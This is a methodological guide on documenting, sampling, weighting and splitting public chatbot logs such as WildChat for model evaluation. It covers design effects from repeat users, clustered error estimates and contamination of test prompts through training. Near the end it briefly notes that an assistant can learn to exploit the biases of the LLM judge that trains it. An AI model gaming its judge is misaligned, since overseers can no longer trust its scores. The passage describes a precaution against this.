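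| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collector | Names, funding, interest in the results | Prolific staff studied Prolific's own panel |
| People | Where they came from and what they received | WildChat's users got free access to GPT-4 |
| Terms | What contributors accepted, and the licence | Kireyev lists a separate licence for each log |
| Dates and models | First and last dates, exact versions, changes to the interface | The March 2023 version of GPT-4, April to June 2023 |
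| Users | Type of identifier, number of users, share of conversations from repeat users | 3,929 hashed IPs, with 88% of conversations from repeat addresses |
| Sample flow | Counts before and after each exclusion | 21,586 English Vicuna-13B conversations, 2,207 of them risky |
| Changes to the text | Redaction, translation, shortening | Biswas and Lin cut answers to 5,000 characters for their classifier |
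| Annotators | Recruitment, number, pay, training, languages, countries | MultiPref's 189 annotators from Prolific |
| Labels | Each person's label as well as the combined one | MultiPref's four labels per item |
| Versions | Release, download date, removals | ShareChat, downloaded on 1 August 2026 |
| Uses | What the data suit and don't suit | Kireyev advises against training refusal classifiers on the labels |

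Documenting the sample flow needs particular care because the denominator changes between steps. ShareChat's release had 129,584 conversations, but Biswas and Lin used only the 44,847 that were in English, came from one of four platforms, and included a user's reply to an answer. Together with 53,160 WildChat conversations, these gave 489,308 pairs of an answer and a reply. The classifier failed to label 25 pairs. In 368,644 of the rest, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that they could check.

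The choice of denominator changes the comparison between the logs. As a share of all labelled exchanges, those in which users questioned or disputed an answer would make up about 24% in ShareChat and 17% in WildChat, and the gap would grow from 5 points to almost 8. Biswas and Lin also state what they failed to record, including the software build behind their classifier. Stating such gaps helps later researchers, since few records are complete.

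Dates in chat logs need checking. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) gives 9 March 2023 as the start of its WildChat data, a month before the service opened. After matching conversations back to the source files, Kireyev found that a few early dates were wrong because some different records shared an identifying code.

Changes to the interface can also look like changes in behaviour. Chatbot Arena's public log begins on 24 April 2023, but the site added its "both are bad" button only on 29 April, as Chen and colleagues point out. Someone who missed this would mistake the new button's effect for a sudden rise in dissatisfaction. Chen and colleagues also recommend recording the date of every verdict on whether an answer is acceptable, since voters' standards rise over time.

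### Annotators and their labels

*Data Cards* (2022), a documentation template, has fields for the number of annotators and their pay, training, expertise, languages, locations and genders. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) adds questions about the task, such as what its designers assumed about annotators and whether they wanted annotators to draw on their own experience or apply a policy. Anyone who reuses the labels needs to know which, because a worker who marks an answer as harmful under a policy may personally find it harmless.

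*Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) recommends releasing each annotator's response alongside the combined label, with statistics on the annotator pool as a whole. Others can then look for disagreements between groups without a detailed public profile of each annotator.

Documentation should also state how many judgements each item received. Jha writes that two of four datasets could not be used to compare annotator pools because they had discarded annotators' identities. This fits the version of HelpSteer2 that Jha examined, but PRISM identifies its participants and lacks only a second rater for each answer.

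### Versions and removals

"WildChat" could mean any of several releases, so the record should give the release name, the download date, the number of conversations and a checksum (a short code that changes if the file does). Deshmukh and colleagues report that WildChat's creators have removed some users' data on request. A removal history can give the date and size of each removal without naming anyone.

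Exact copies of a dataset help others repeat a study, but they can also keep a conversation in circulation after its author has withdrawn it. Kireyev avoids this by releasing labels for 354,127 conversations without the text, along with codes that match the labels to the original logs. Anyone who rebuilds the dataset takes the text from the current release of those logs, so withdrawn conversations are left out, though later researchers may get a slightly smaller sample.

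### A sampling procedure

With a good record, an evaluator can choose a sample deliberately instead of taking whatever the log contains. The steps work best in this order:

1. State the target population.
2. Fix the release and the range of dates.
3. Remove templated prompts.
4. Cap the number of conversations per user.
5. Divide the remaining conversations into strata, such as topics or languages, and sample from each.
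6. Weight the results to known shares of the target population.
7. If anything needs tuning, split the data by user.
8. Check whether the models under test trained on the data.

An evaluator who defines the target population as "adults in Britain who use a free chatbot for everyday tasks" knows which languages and topics to look for, but can only make claims about those people. The evaluator also has to decide whether the claim is about the average conversation or the average user, because heavy users count for more in an average over conversations.

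Recent data are usually better. Williams and colleagues found that recent ChatGPT traffic predicted misbehaviour more accurately than WildChat. But if the sample covers a very short period, school exams or the launch of a popular feature may skew it.

Removing templated prompts also removes genuine common requests. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations of models' behaviour, groups WildChat prompts that share their first 100 characters and keeps at most five from each group. If 300 people in a log of 10,000 conversations type the same short question, this limit cuts its share from 3% to about 0.05%. An evaluator could correct this by weighting each group by its number of separate users, but that would not work for WildChat's later templates, which came from many addresses, so someone still has to read the largest groups.

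Capping conversations per user is safer than removing heavy users. Hicke and Tomlinson dropped 3,099 WildChat addresses that looked like shared networks. These were under 0.2% of all addresses but accounted for 677,000 conversations, or 21% of the log. A cap would have kept some conversations from each address. However, it would undercount an office whose 50 employees share one address, and it makes the sample reflect the average user more and the average conversation less.

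Stratified sampling ensures that rare topics or languages have enough conversations to analyse. It also gives small groups too much influence on the overall result unless the evaluator weights each group by its share of the full dataset. Any mistakes by the classifier that sorted the conversations carry over into the sample.

### How many independent conversations a sample contains

One person's conversations tend to resemble each other, so 20 of them carry less information than 20 from different people. The statistician Leslie Kish's design effect measures the loss. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance under simple random sampling. If every user contributes m conversations and the correlation within users is r:

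design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Suppose a sample has 10,000 conversations, 20 from each of 500 users, and r is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the sample gives about the same precision as 10,000 / 2.9 = 3,450 independent conversations. Margins of error grow by a factor of the square root of 2.9, or about 1.7. For a failure rate of 20%, the margin rises from 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points.

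The true correlation may well be higher than 0.1. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people chatbots name in their answers, found a correlation of 0.258 among the 20 observations for each prompt, so its 2,400 observations gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. Biswas and Lin measured a correlation of 0.207 within conversations for whether users questioned or disputed answers. Neither figure is for conversations by the same user, but they suggest that 0.1 is not a pessimistic assumption.

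Conversations are also spread much less evenly across users in real logs than in this example. When users contribute different numbers of conversations, m in the formula becomes the sum of the squares of those numbers divided by their total. In another log of 10,000 conversations by 500 users, 490 people might write 10 each and ten people 510 each. The average would still be 20, but m would be 265 and the design effect 27.4. The table shows what a cap would do to each log.

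| Cap per user | Even log: conversations kept | Even log: independent equivalent | Uneven log: conversations kept | Uneven log: independent equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 3,450 | 10,000 | 365 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 3,450 | 5,100 | 2,630 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 2,630 | 5,000 | 2,630 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 1,790 | 2,500 | 1,790 |
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

A cap of 20 discards almost half of the uneven log and makes the remainder seven times as informative. A cap of one wastes data in both logs. If r is 0.1, conversations from the same 500 people can't be more informative than 5,000 independent ones, however many are collected.

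Some WildChat users contribute far more than others. Deshmukh and colleagues sorted the dataset's story prompts into 24,291 groups of related revisions by 2,583 presumed users. The typical user had one group, while one user, who may be several people, had 5,560.

Kireyev found that allowing for repeat users made the standard error in one WildChat sample 6.55 times as large, which implies a design effect of about 43. The conversations came from 10,130 addresses, with an average of just under three each, so the formula for equal-sized groups would give a design effect of at most 3. A few heavy users probably explain most of the difference, though Kireyev's method also weighted some conversations more than others.

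The choice of group matters too. When Kireyev grouped near-identical prompts, the estimated effect of a refusal in that sample ranged from +0.3 to +16.0 percentage points, which excludes zero. Grouping by user gave a wider range that includes zero. LMSYS-Chat-1M allows only grouping by prompt, so the same result there would have looked conclusive.

A clustered standard error avoids the need to assume equal groups or guess r. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives this formula, where s is a conversation's score, s̄ the average score and n the number of conversations:

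clustered SE = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

The sum covers every ordered pair of different conversations by the same user. If a user's scores tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. The result is unreliable when a few users dominate, which is another reason to cap them first. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cautions that using an effective sample size in the usual failure-rate formulas gives only an approximation.

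When two models answer the same prompts, a hard prompt lowers both scores, so its effect largely cancels out of the difference between them. *Who Gets Named* therefore compares models within each prompt, and notes that adjusting for the usual design effect would correct in the wrong direction. The differences can still cluster by user, for example if one model suits the taste of a user who wrote 500 stories.

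### Weighting, and the people it cannot supply

Weighting adjusts a log so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the target population. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) used weighting after rewriting test questions in different styles, because easy questions could remain in the set more often than hard ones. It sorted the questions into ten levels of difficulty and weighted each level to restore its original share.

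The example below applies the same idea to WildChat, using the shares that Hicke and Tomlinson measured at the end of their study period in 2024 and hypothetical failure rates for a model. Each weight is Copilot's share divided by WildChat's.

| Type of request | WildChat share | Copilot share | Weight | Failure rate (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating text | 55.3% | 11.6% | 0.21 | 4% |
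| Looking up facts | 16.6% | 49.2% | 2.96 | 10% |
| Everything else | 28.1% | 39.2% | 1.40 | 6% |

- Unweighted: 0.553 × 4% + 0.166 × 10% + 0.281 × 6% = 5.6%
- Weighted: 0.116 × 4% + 0.492 × 10% + 0.392 × 6% = 7.7%

The weighted figure is a better estimate for Copilot, provided the model fails equally often on the same type of request in both places. But uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, roughly by a factor equal to the average squared weight. Here that is 2.03, so 10,000 independent conversations would give about as much precision as 4,900 equally weighted ones. If the sample also had a design effect of 2.9, the effective sample size would be only about 1,700.

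To weight a sample, the evaluator also needs trustworthy figures for the share of use that falls in each category. Companies publish some of these figures, but they cover one product at one time. For the comparison to make sense, the evaluator also has to sort the log using the same categories and instructions as the company.

Weighting a sample cannot make up for people who are missing from it. Requests to open a particular website made up 1.7% of Copilot's conversations by the end of the period, but WildChat has almost none. If a sample of 10,000 WildChat conversations contained three, each would have to count as 57 to match Copilot's share, and one odd case could change the result. If the sample contained none, weighting could not add them.

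People who would never visit Hugging Face may also ask for the same things differently from WildChat's users, and weighting by topic can't correct for that. The evaluator can at least show how much missing requests could change the failure rate. Suppose 10% of the target population's requests are of kinds missing from the log, and the 7.7% failure rate holds for the other 90%. The overall rate could then range from about 7%, if the model never fails on the missing requests, to about 17%, if it always does. If that range is too wide, the evaluator needs new data or a narrower claim.

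### Splits and training data

An evaluator who uses part of a log to tune something, such as a judge's instructions, has to test it on the rest. A random split of conversations could put one version of a person's story in the tuning data and another in the test data. Naous and colleagues instead split WildChat by user within each country, with 90% of users for training, 5% for validation and 5% for the final test. To check both this split and their removal of near-duplicates, they compared seven-word phrases in the training and test prompts and found an overlap of only 4.19%. Splitting by user can let one very heavy user dominate a small test set, but capping each user's contribution before the split prevents this.

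A log used to evaluate models may also have been used to train them. Hicke and Tomlinson note that researchers use WildChat both to fine-tune models and to build benchmarks. Most of these prompts have no answer key to memorise, but Cohere's experiment with Arena data suggests that a model can still learn what a log's users ask for and like.

If a developer publishes its training data, an evaluator can search it for phrases from the test prompts. Some matches will be ordinary expressions, so deleting every matching prompt would remove common requests from the test. If the data isn't public, the evaluator can compare the model's results on old and new prompts. Suppose the model wins 60% of comparisons on prompts from a public chat log against a rival that never trained on that log, but only 52% on prompts people wrote after both models came out. The drop suggests that training on the log helped,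 though people may also have started asking for different things.

Keeping test prompts private, as WildBench did before its release, protects them better while it lasts. As a further precaution in their experiment with simulated users, Suh and colleagues built a second simulator from WildChat conversations with other models in a different period, and used it only for testing. They also used different LLM judges for training and for WildBench, because an assistant can learn to exploit the biases of the judge that trains it. Both simulators were still built from conversations with people who had chosen to use WildChat, so doing well with the second one is weak evidence that an assistant would suit anyone else.
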